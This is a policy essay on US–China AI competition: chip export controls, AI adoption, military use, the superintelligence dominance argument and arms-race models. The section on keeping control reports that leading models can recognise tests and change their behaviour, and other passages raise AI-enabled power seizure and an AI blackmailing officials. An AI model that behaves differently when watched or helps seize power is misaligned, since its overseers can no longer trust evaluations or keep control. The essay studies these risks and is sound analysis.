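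*America's AI Export Strategy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, argues that Washington should respect other countries' right to tax and regulate technology companies as long as they don't discriminate. It warns that dismissing these concerns could push partners toward Chinese suppliers. GPPi reports that Nokia, Ericsson, SAP and Siemens have shown some enthusiasm for joining the American export program as suppliers, even as European governments look for ways to depend less on American technology.

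### The conflict over chips

Under one pillar of the Plan, the White House wants both to sell the American stack to every country willing to join its alliance and to keep adversaries "from free-riding on our innovation and investment". Sacks wanted to reconcile these aims by withholding the leading chips from China and selling them freely to almost everyone else. This works only if the chips stay in the countries where American companies sell them and Chinese developers cannot use them remotely.

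People who accept both aims still disagree about which should come first. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that support for spreading American AI quickly came mainly from business and from analysts who expected powerful AI to take longer to arrive. Those expectations largely explain their view. If AI could transform military power within two years, keeping compute from a rival now would matter more than market share in 2035. If progress is gradual, customers won today could be worth more than a temporary lead in models. The same analysis described a middle position, in which Washington uses chips to bargain for concessions from other governments.

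The Plan proposes several ways to enforce the limits, including checking the location of advanced chips. A chip can exchange signals with a computer at a known place, and because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers from that computer. The White House also wanted more inspections in countries where smugglers divert chips. If allies sold China what America would not, the White House was prepared to use tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American controls to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

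None of these measures stops a Chinese company from renting American chips that stay in another country. A location check would confirm that a chip was in Malaysia, even while a developer in Beijing was using it to train a model.

### Chip decisions from 2025 to early 2026

President Biden's last major chip policy was the AI diffusion rule, published on January 15, 2025. It required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy with few limits, most other countries faced caps, and China and other arms-embargoed countries remained excluded. The administration wanted to spread American AI while keeping large clusters of chips under American control, but the rule annoyed countries in the middle tier and companies that wanted to sell to them.

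Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. That month the Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised the administration to keep some form of country tiers, give better treatment to partners such as India, Israel and Poland, and do more to stop smuggling. It warned that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from major markets and could endanger the US lead in AI. The administration instead negotiated with individual governments, beginning with the Gulf deals.

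The administration changed its policy on direct sales to China several times. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for China to comply with earlier American limits. The H20 does only about 15% as many calculations per second as the H200, so it is poor for training models, but its memory is nearly as fast, so it runs trained models well. In April 2025 the administration began to require a license to sell it to China, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar loss on unsold stock. In July the administration said it would grant licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained on CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to become hooked on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

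On December 8, 2025, Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip more than six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government. In January 2026, nine months after the government blocked the H20, Commerce changed its rules to consider H200 sales case by case. Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits.

The Next Web described the overall direction of policy as a shift from controlling exports to promoting them. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, described a dual policy of tighter review for advanced chips and packaged exports of the American stack. The Fudan account fits later events better, because the administration expanded both the chip review and the export packages in November 2026.

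### The November 2026 rule on data centers

On November 16, 2026, Commerce named the 33 consortia and announced new limits on where chips can go. The rule, which took effect three days later, requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the center will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an arms embargo. A company in Singapore or Germany with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. Data centers that already serve such customers must obtain a license within 90 days or risk losing access to American chips. Commerce exempted the recommendation systems of online stores and social media.

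The Bureau of Industry and Security also closed a route through foreign chip factories. A factory must presume that certain advanced designs are for restricted AI chips unless it has evidence otherwise, and the rule gives designers in restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. The bureau also formally removed Biden's diffusion rule from the regulations, eighteen months after Commerce announced its end.

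Sellers now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file certain reports. The Commerce Department threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion of the rules.

This creates a conflict with the export program. GPPi had named Brazil and Indonesia among the large markets where it expected the program to compete with Chinese suppliers, and both countries have joined China's new AI organization, WAICO. A Brazilian company that wants to build its own data center with Nvidia chips now needs Washington's permission, while an American company building one in Brazil may not. This requirement makes the consortia's priority in licensing more valuable, but it also gives Brazilian officials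 who feared dependence on the United States a new example to cite.

Enforcement will be difficult because chips pass through many intermediaries before they reach a data center. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that American policymakers were scrutinizing Megaspeed, a company said to have made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip limits in the annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

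### Whether sales keep China dependent on Nvidia

Supporters of selling chips to China argue that each Nvidia sale takes a customer from Huawei and keeps Chinese programmers writing for CUDA. Most Chinese models are still designed to run on Nvidia hardware, which suggests that Chinese developers do depend on it. This dependence also gives Washington leverage, since it could cut off the supply later.

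Beijing's response to the H200 decision counts against the argument, because American chip sales can't make China dependent if its government prevents them. After Washington approved limited exports, Chinese officials discouraged developers in China from buying the chips, according to an article in Lawfare. The H200 was better than anything those developers could buy at home, but the officials wanted to steer demand toward Chinese chipmakers. They apparently agreed with Lutnick that American chips would create dependence, so they tried to keep the chips out.

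Chip sales to China may also take less business from Huawei than their supporters expect. Huawei produces only a small fraction as much AI compute as Nvidia. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an H200 shipped to China adds to the country's total supply rather than replacing a Huawei chip. The sales do give Nvidia revenue to spend on research, but it already sells far more chips elsewhere.

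### Whether denial speeds up Chinese chips and open models

Opponents of the controls argue that they force China to build alternatives. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which restrictions appeared to encourage China to replace foreign technology with its own. After American restrictions cut Huawei off from parts of Google's Android ecosystem, for example, it developed OpenHarmony, an open operating system on which other Chinese companies could build. Beijing's reaction to the H200 complicates the argument, because if Chinese officials promote domestic chips even when better American ones are for sale, lifting the controls would not end China's effort to build its own.

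The most direct evidence on open models is that Chinese developers copied LLM code projects more often around major American policy events. Jin and colleagues found that the difference between Chinese and American developers was largest around the controls that directly restricted access to advanced chips, though the average Chinese increase was only about one extra copy per project every seven weeks. During the same years, the Chinese startups Z.ai and Moonshot began releasing more of their models openly.

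Developers who fear losing access to American technology have good reason to prefer software they can keep and run themselves, so a link with the controls is plausible. But the release of a popular model in the same week as an American announcement could produce a similar jump. Releasing models openly also helps a company with few chips for serving customers, because other companies then pay for the computing. The controls probably strengthened China's open ecosystem, but the data don't show how large it would have been without them.

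This effect matters for the Plan because open models are China's main advantage in spreading its technology abroad. Chip controls could therefore protect America's lead in models while helping China win users. The same study found limits to that spread. Researchers at American companies work with Chinese models and mention them in papers, but US patents rarely mention them, perhaps because corporate lawyers consider them a political risk.

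### Whether denial slows Chinese developers

Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, partly because of export controls, but their best models have stayed within months of the frontier. This is weak evidence that withholding chips doesn't work, because China was never fully cut off. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until the United States tightened its controls in October 2023. Other developers smuggled chips or rented them in foreign data centers. Renting them was legal until the new rule.

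The clearest sign that compute is a constraint comes from Moonshot. The company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centers, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a forecast, and Moonshot has an interest in how governments respond to it, but a delay of that size is plausible. If better methods triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, a developer that loses half its compute needs about seven and a half months to make up the loss.

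Chinese developers could reduce the delay by using more Huawei chips or finding more efficient methods. Beijing could also let them buy the H200, which would quickly replace some of the lost computing power, so going without those chips would be China's choice. The new rule will be a better test of withholding computing power than the earlier controls, since it targets the renting they still allowed. Existing data centers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, so any slowdown would appear mainly in Chinese models trained after that date.

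## What leadership brings in economic and military advantage

The White House said the country with the largest AI ecosystem would gain "broad economic and military benefits." Both depend heavily on how well a country uses AI. A country can buy or download a good model, but its companies and armed forces still have to reorganize their work around it. The main exception would be an AI so powerful that its owner could dominate every rival before any of them caught up. Several conditions would have to hold for that to happen, and progress in 2026 has made some of them more plausible.

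### Makers' profits and users' gains

A country can profit from AI by selling it or by using it. At September 2026 rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $105 billion a year. The American economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, so if AI raised output by 1%, the gain would be more than $300 billion annually.

AI developers also keep less than their revenue suggests. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, estimates that the AI race may require up to $9 trillion of capital spending over five years, or about $1.8 trillion a year. The generative AI industry was taking in about $175 billion a year in June, so its revenue would have to grow roughly tenfold to match that spending. Revenue is growing fast enough that this could happen, but for now the surest profits go to suppliers of scarce hardware, such as Nvidia.

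Competition between developers passes much of the benefit to users. If a hospital pays $1 for AI work that saves it $10, it keeps $9 whether the model is American or Chinese. A country without a leading developer can therefore gain a great deal from AI, although it risks losing access if its supplier's government intervenes.

The benefits may not be widely shared within a country either. Ferguson cites research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson on the occupations that AI affects most, such as software development and customer service. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs fell by 6% in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, while older workers' employment rose. Critics say Brynjolfsson may be mistaking the effects of other changes, such as higher interest rates, for the effect of AI.

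### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

The White House called slow adoption the bottleneck. In the text archived by AGORA, it calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry and for federal agencies to give language models to every employee whose work could benefit.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers the fullest historical argument for putting adoption first. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that great powers rose by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, through their whole economies, even if another country invented them. These technologies keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more useful. Many scholars instead believe that a country rises by inventing such a technology and dominating the new industries around it.

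Arithmetic shows why this could be true. If an industry that makes up 2% of the economy doubles its output with the same workers and equipment, the economy grows by 2%. If a new technology raises output by 10% in industries that make up 60% of the economy, the economy grows by 6%. But the larger gain takes decades, because thousands of companies have to redesign their work. Ding therefore gives most weight to education that produces many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology, rather than a few brilliant scientists.

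Japan in the 1980s is a useful comparison for the AI race, because many people expected it to overtake the United States. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, but American companies spread computers more quickly and widely through the rest of the economy, helped by universities that trained large numbers of computer scientists. American productivity surged in the 1990s and Japan's challenge faded.

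*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book and his reply. The reviewers mostly accept that scholars have paid too much attention to invention, but one of them, David Kang, doubts the Japanese case. He argues that Japan had too few people to match the American economy and then grew by less than 1% a year for three decades because its governments avoided reform. China has four times America's population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person.

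Ding replied that Japan's challenge was real. In the early 1990s its output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%, while China's total is now about 65%. The two figures for Japan don't fit together well, because Japan had about half as many people as America, so 85% of American output per person would have made its economy only a little over 40% as large. The 71% probably reflects the strong yen of the time. Kang's objection therefore still stands. Japan's case shows that dominating electronics was not enough, but it doesn't show that adopting computers faster would have been.

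Daniel Drezner objects that the theory is hard to use in advance, because nobody can be sure which technologies will prove general-purpose. This is less of a problem for AI now that the same models write software, prove theorems and answer customers. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a harder problem, which is that Ding doesn't specify which kinds of training work, so a reader may credit whatever the successful country happened to do. Ding answered that the institutions changed, from night lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but always spread engineering knowledge.

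Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is different because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Unlike electricity, AI can already do some of the work needed to adopt it. An AI agent can, for example, rewrite a company's software so that the company can use more AI. If agents did most of the adapting, a shortage of engineers would matter less and the quality of the models would matter more. The economic benefits would then be closer to what the White House expects.

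In an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said his book explains only how technology contributed to Britain's rise, if technology was the driving force.

### American and Chinese adoption

People who agree that adoption matters most still disagree about which country is ahead. Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better at spreading key technologies. In his book, he points to the country's larger base of software engineers and its companies' greater use of information technology. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) cites the same book but concludes that China may be years ahead.

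For China, Klaassen and McDonald mostly count machines and public services. Besides its many industrial robots, China has 18 fully automated port terminals and 27 more under construction. DeepSeek's models are in use at 260 hospitals, less than 1% of China's more than 38,000. Klaassen and McDonald report that 40% of companies in the United States and Europe have integrated AI into their work, but they give no comparable figure for China.

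The results of company surveys also depend on the question and on who answers. The US Census Bureau found that about 18% of American companies were using AI in early 2026, less than half of Klaassen and McDonald's figure. The bureau's survey includes many small businesses, which use AI less than large ones.

Figures for individuals conflict even more. Microsoft estimated that about 28% of working-age Americans and 16% of working-age Chinese used generative AI in the second half of 2025. China's official internet statistics agency counted about 600 million users at the end of that year, more than 40% of the population. Microsoft extrapolates from activity on devices that run its software, so it can easily miss people who use Chinese apps on their phones. The Chinese agency asks people whether they use AI, and a person who tried a chatbot once may say yes. Neither figure measures how much work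 people do with AI.

China has a clearer advantage in public attitudes. Klaassen and McDonald cite a 2025 Edelman survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. They argue that Western governments need to earn trust through independent safety tests and worker protections. Distrust is already slowing data center construction. Ferguson reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 American projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025.

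The 2026 evidence suggests that America leads in office work and software, where its companies spend the most on AI, and that China leads in factories and ports. It doesn't show which country gains more productivity. Klaassen and McDonald cite an MIT report that 95% of American AI projects had no measurable effect on profits, but the report relied on interviews, a small survey and public announcements from 2025. AI agents have improved so much since then that the figure is a poor guide to the present.

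### China's AI Plus initiative

China's government has made AI adoption a national target. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for "AI Plus", an initiative to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The name recalls "Internet Plus", a 2015 program that encouraged traditional industries to go online.

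China's government wants more than 70% adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, it wants AI to support a new stage of the country's economy and society. To meet these goals, ministries and local governments can fund pilot projects, open up public data, set industry standards and buy AI for their own use. The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 also includes AI Plus.

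The State Council didn't explain what the 70% is a share of. A phone with a built-in AI model could count, even if its owner never used the model. The historian Victor Seow asked in his review of Ding's book who decides what counts as successful adoption. That question matters for AI Plus because local officials who have to meet a target may report every chatbot on a city website as a success.

The initiative could still work. A factory owner may be more willing to invest if the local government pays for a trial and nearby suppliers are also investing. But Ding suggests that decentralized systems may be better at training people for a technology whose uses nobody can predict. Chinese officials may push companies toward uses that count toward official targets, while American companies can choose the ones that are profitable.

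### From a better model to a stronger military

A better model helps an army only after the army has bought it, connected it to military data, trained people to use it and changed how units fight. To use a model that finds enemy vehicles in drone video, for example, the military first has to approve it for secret networks. Engineers then need footage from the right sensors, which may be stored in systems that can't exchange files. Soldiers have to learn when the model makes mistakes, and commanders have to decide who may order a strike based on its reports. A faster model makes little difference if every report still waits an hour for a senior officer.

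These delays can cancel out a lead in models. Suppose country A's best model is eight months ahead of country B's. If A's military takes 24 months to put a new model into service, its soldiers use what A's companies built two years ago. If B's military takes 12 months, its soldiers have the equivalent of what A's companies built 20 months ago, which is better than what A's soldiers have.

The White House addressed several of these delays in the Plan. According to AGORA, the White House asked the Defense Department to identify the skills its workforce needs, set up a virtual site for testing AI and autonomous systems, and list the tasks it most wants to automate. It also asked the department to switch permanently to AI for each of these tasks as soon as practicable once AI can do it. The White House wanted agreements that would give the military priority access to commercial computing power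 in a national emergency, and data centers secure enough to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. It acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model gives a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

The Pentagon has since made rapid AI adoption a priority. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian staff. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to make the newest models available within 30 days of their public release. He started seven flagship projects, including work on drone swarms and on AI agents for planning battles, and created a board that could waive internal rules standing in the way. In his order, he judged that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed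 those of imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend.

The 30-day goal shortens the first delay much more than the others. An analyst can use a new chatbot the day it arrives, but a drone unit has to practice with a new system first. The armed forces also don't automatically benefit from America's lead in models, because the government depends on companies that may refuse some military uses. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

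Most of these delays don't apply to software-only work. Hacking and intelligence analysis don't require new factories or vehicles, so a better model can help almost immediately. A model only a few months behind in general ability can also be much further behind in a skill that matters to intelligence agencies, as Kimi K3's poor results in the British and American hacking tests showed.

AI could favor either attackers or defenders on the battlefield. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon guesses that it will help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can target them. But he warns that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He expects the largest military effect to come from using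 AI to make weapons factories far more productive. That would favor a country with a strong manufacturing base, and China has about 105 million manufacturing workers to America's 13 million.

### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

All these benefits would be gradual, and a rival could match them. But some people believe the first owner of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning behind this view, which they call the "dominance doctrine".

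On this view, AI takes over AI research and the leader gets further ahead. The leader then uses its AI to design and run new weapons, cyberattacks and automated factories, until it can disarm any opponent while suffering little harm itself. It could use that power, or just the threat of it, to shut down every other advanced AI program, which would make its lead permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs.

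This is the best argument for calling AI a winner-take-all race. It holds only if AI ability jumps quickly, rivals fail to copy or stop the system, the system works against a country with nuclear weapons, and its owner keeps control of it.

### A fast jump in ability

An eight-month lead is worth more when progress is faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, eight months would equal almost seven years of progress at the ordinary pace. If AI compressed a century into one year, eight months would equal 67 years, roughly the time between the first airplane and the Moon landing.

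Events in 2026 have made a fast jump more plausible. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose by 19 points between December 2025 and November 2026, compared with an earlier trend of 14 points a year. The year's results in mathematics also weakened the long-standing criticism that language models reason poorly.

However, even if AI improved suddenly, weapons would improve more slowly. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, parts, tests and thousands of decisions by people who may disagree. AI could speed up each of these, and robots could eventually build the factories, but today's industrial base would have to build the first robot factories. A sudden jump is most likely in software, where cyberattacks could change the balance of power before new hardware did.

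### Keeping rivals from copying or stopping it

The leader would also need to stay ahead of everyone else long enough to use its advantage. So far no company has managed this. According to Amadori and colleagues, an Anthropic presentation to investors predicted that the developers of the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. The prediction could still come true, but several companies have held the lead since, and the best Chinese models remain only months behind.

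Dan Wang expects Chinese developers to follow an American breakthrough closely. In the letter that the Lowy Institute quoted, he allowed one exception, for an advantage that is immediately decisive. If the jump is fast enough, followers might not have the few months they need to catch up.

Espionage could shorten the time a rival needs to catch up. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes in the Perry World House collection that hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and that Anthropic announced protection against sophisticated non-state attackers only in 2025. Defending a model against a determined government is much harder. But a rival that stole a model would still have fewer chips to run it on. A country with seven times the compute could run about seven times as many copies, so theft would reduce the leader's advantage without removing it.

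Rivals might instead try to sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of such attacks to stop any country from racing to superintelligence. A RAND researcher replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. If the researcher is right, the leader could probably finish building superintelligence, which strengthens the case for a decisive advantage.

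### Using it against a nuclear power

Nuclear weapons are the greatest obstacle to turning superintelligence into dominance. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain that the Cold War powers avoided total war because each could expect the other to answer a nuclear attack with a second strike that would destroy it. To dominate a nuclear power, the leader in AI would have to destroy or disable that power's weapons in advance, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

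Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. AI might also break into the networks that carry launch orders.

Fearon answers that the attack would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons, and an attack has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13%. Even if the attack is 99.9% reliable against each weapon, there is about an 18% chance that at least one survives, and a single surviving weapon could destroy a city. The attacker could not test the whole operation beforehand, so it could not be confident in those percentages.

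The defender can also make the task harder, often with technology it already has. Fearon lists many countermeasures:

- It can add decoys and move its weapons at random, which even a superintelligent attacker could not predict without seeing the result.
- It can hide missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Qinghai in China, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces can't follow.
- It can disconnect launch systems from outside networks and send orders with random codes printed on paper.
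- It can overwhelm or avoid missile defenses with maneuvering missiles, underwater drones or small bombs smuggled into the attacker's country in advance.

Russia has already responded to American missile defense by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Fearon also argues that economic growth would not overcome deterrence. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous for countries many times richer.

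The arithmetic treats the 200 weapons as independent, but one cyberattack on the command system could disable many of them together. Fearon replies that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans, but changing opinions in a conversation doesn't show that an AI could control a missile crew.

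Another weakness in the argument is that submarines and new missiles take years to build, so a sudden jump might leave an arsenal exposed before its owner could adapt. But an attacker would also need new hardware, in much larger quantities, while a defender could disperse its submarines and disconnect its computers within days or weeks.

Rendall and colleagues make the more basic objection that people guessing whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them, and that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Fearon replies to this sort of argument that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, nobody can plan for it, and racing to build it makes no sense because no one could trust even their own government with such power. He gives good reasons to expect nuclear deterrence to survive AI that is a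 much better version of today's, but those reasons are weaker for AI whose abilities nobody can describe.

### Keeping control of it

An AI system gives its owner an advantage only while the owner can control it. Amadori and colleagues identify the assumption of control as the main difference between people who expect superintelligence to bring dominance and those who expect it to bring human extinction. Both groups expect systems with similar abilities, but the second doubts that anyone will be able to control them.

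Today's models usually follow instructions, and developers can use AI to supervise other AI. But no developer has yet shown that it can make a superintelligence follow instructions. In 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve this problem. Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often recognize a test and sometimes change their behavior because of it, so good test results are weak evidence that they will obey elsewhere.

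The owner might also be a company or a few officials rather than a country. Amadori and colleagues think a state that won the race might not remain stable, and Fearon cites research on how leaders could use loyal AI systems to seize power. An American company could therefore reach superintelligence first without giving the American public the benefits the White House promised.

### How likely the whole chain is

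A decisive advantage requires all four conditions to hold. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%. At 80% each, it would be 41%. But the conditions aren't independent. A faster jump could make a lead decisive because rivals would have less time to copy the system or protect their weapons. It would also give the owner less time to make the system safe, which makes it less likely that anyone controls the result.

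The first condition looks more likely than it did a year ago, but the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed short, which counts against the second. Nobody has tested the third, and the fourth remains unsolved. Even a small chance of one government or company dominating the world justifies some precautions. Protecting models from theft and disconnecting nuclear command systems from outside networks would be worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrived.

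## Whether China is racing, and what racing does to safety and regulation

China's government wants the country to lead in AI, and some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but the government has not made AGI a national goal. If American leaders race to AGI anyway, they may give the Chinese government a reason to race too, and give developers in both countries a reason to take more risks.

### What China's government is aiming for

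In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that China does not appear to be racing to AGI. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's AI as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The 2024 resolution on reform, which President Xi Jinping helped draft, concerns economic development and technological bottlenecks. When Chinese models caught up with Western ones in 2024, the government put more effort into promoting their use, above all through AI Plus. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a large state project to build AGI.

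China spends a fraction of what America does on AI, which also suggests that it isn't racing to build AGI. So does its officials' resistance to Nvidia's H200. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that none of the chips had reached the approved Chinese buyers. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the world, would be unlikely to turn down the best chips it could buy. Refusing them makes more sense if Beijing expects a long competition and wants its own suppliers.

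Rendall and colleagues add that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons research. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence came almost entirely from American-linked groups, some with a commercial interest in it.

Public documents can't rule out a secret program, and Chinese views may have changed as LLMs improved. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments from May 2026, one contributor described a growing worry in Beijing that American companies might develop powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed to attack. The contributor expected China to write stricter rules for AI agents while speeding up their development.

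### Chinese companies and the October 2026 export rules

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective. But a company's ambition is weak evidence of its government's plans. In the United States, for example, OpenAI has pursued AGI since it began, while Krishnan, the White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

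In 2024 China's government set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). China needs chips for phones, cars and weapons as well as AI, so the fund is stronger evidence that China wants independence from foreign suppliers than that it is racing to AGI.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but lets companies keep serving foreigners through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public. Rendall and colleagues considered controls of this kind missing from the supposed race, so the draft weakens that part of their argument. But a government trying to reach AGI first would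 probably first stop its best developers from giving their models away, whereas the draft offers simpler licenses for open-source releases.

China is clearly competing with the United States for leadership in AI. The evidence that its government is rushing to build AGI is much weaker, though the government could change course quickly because Chinese companies already have the staff and the ambition.

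### How talk of a race can start one

A security dilemma arises when one country's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind, leaving both less secure. In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. The United States was in fact ahead, but the American build-up that followed gave Soviet leaders a reason to expand their own arsenal.

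The pattern may be repeating with AI. The United States restricted chip sales partly because it feared Chinese military AI. China then promoted its own chips and drafted controls on its own technology, and American officials can now cite both as proof that the race is real. Arbel and Tokson argue that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma, because each country sees the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent.

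Whether talk can start a race depends on how dangerous the countries think racing is. Suppose countries A and B each choose between developing AI carefully and racing. The table shows A's score for each outcome, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). B's scores mirror A's.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's score if racing is fairly safe | A's score if racing is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 3 |
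| Race | Careful | 4 | 2 |
| Careful | Race | 1 | 0 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 1 |

If racing is fairly safe, A does better by racing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by being careful. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present this prisoner's dilemma as the reasoning of people who want to race. They reject this reasoning because they think it exaggerates the prize and ignores the risks, and because racing makes the other country more likely to race.

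If racing is dangerous, a country should race only if it expects its rival to. Two countries can then both stay careful, but they will race if each suspects the other will. A false report that one of them is racing would therefore be enough to start a race that neither wanted.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a mathematical model of two companies that can change their speed at any moment. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only joint restraint is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint more likely, but in one version of the model racing remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as development.

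Arbel and Tokson's charge is therefore plausible for AGI, where many experts think racing is dangerous and China's intentions are unclear. It explains less of the wider competition, because China announced its goal of AI leadership in 2017, before most of the American talk about a race.

### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition could push developers to take risks. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, set by chance between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

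A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The maximum ability, µ, determines how much a team can gain by taking risks. If µ is 0.1, the weakest team can catch the strongest by giving up a tenth of its safety. If µ is 3, a team that drops every precaution makes up only a third of the largest possible difference in ability.

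Suppose two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, and both choose a safety of 0.5. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, because the winner's AI avoids disaster half the time, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But the cut also makes disaster 0.01 more likely in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. These effects cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety of s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that number is above 1.

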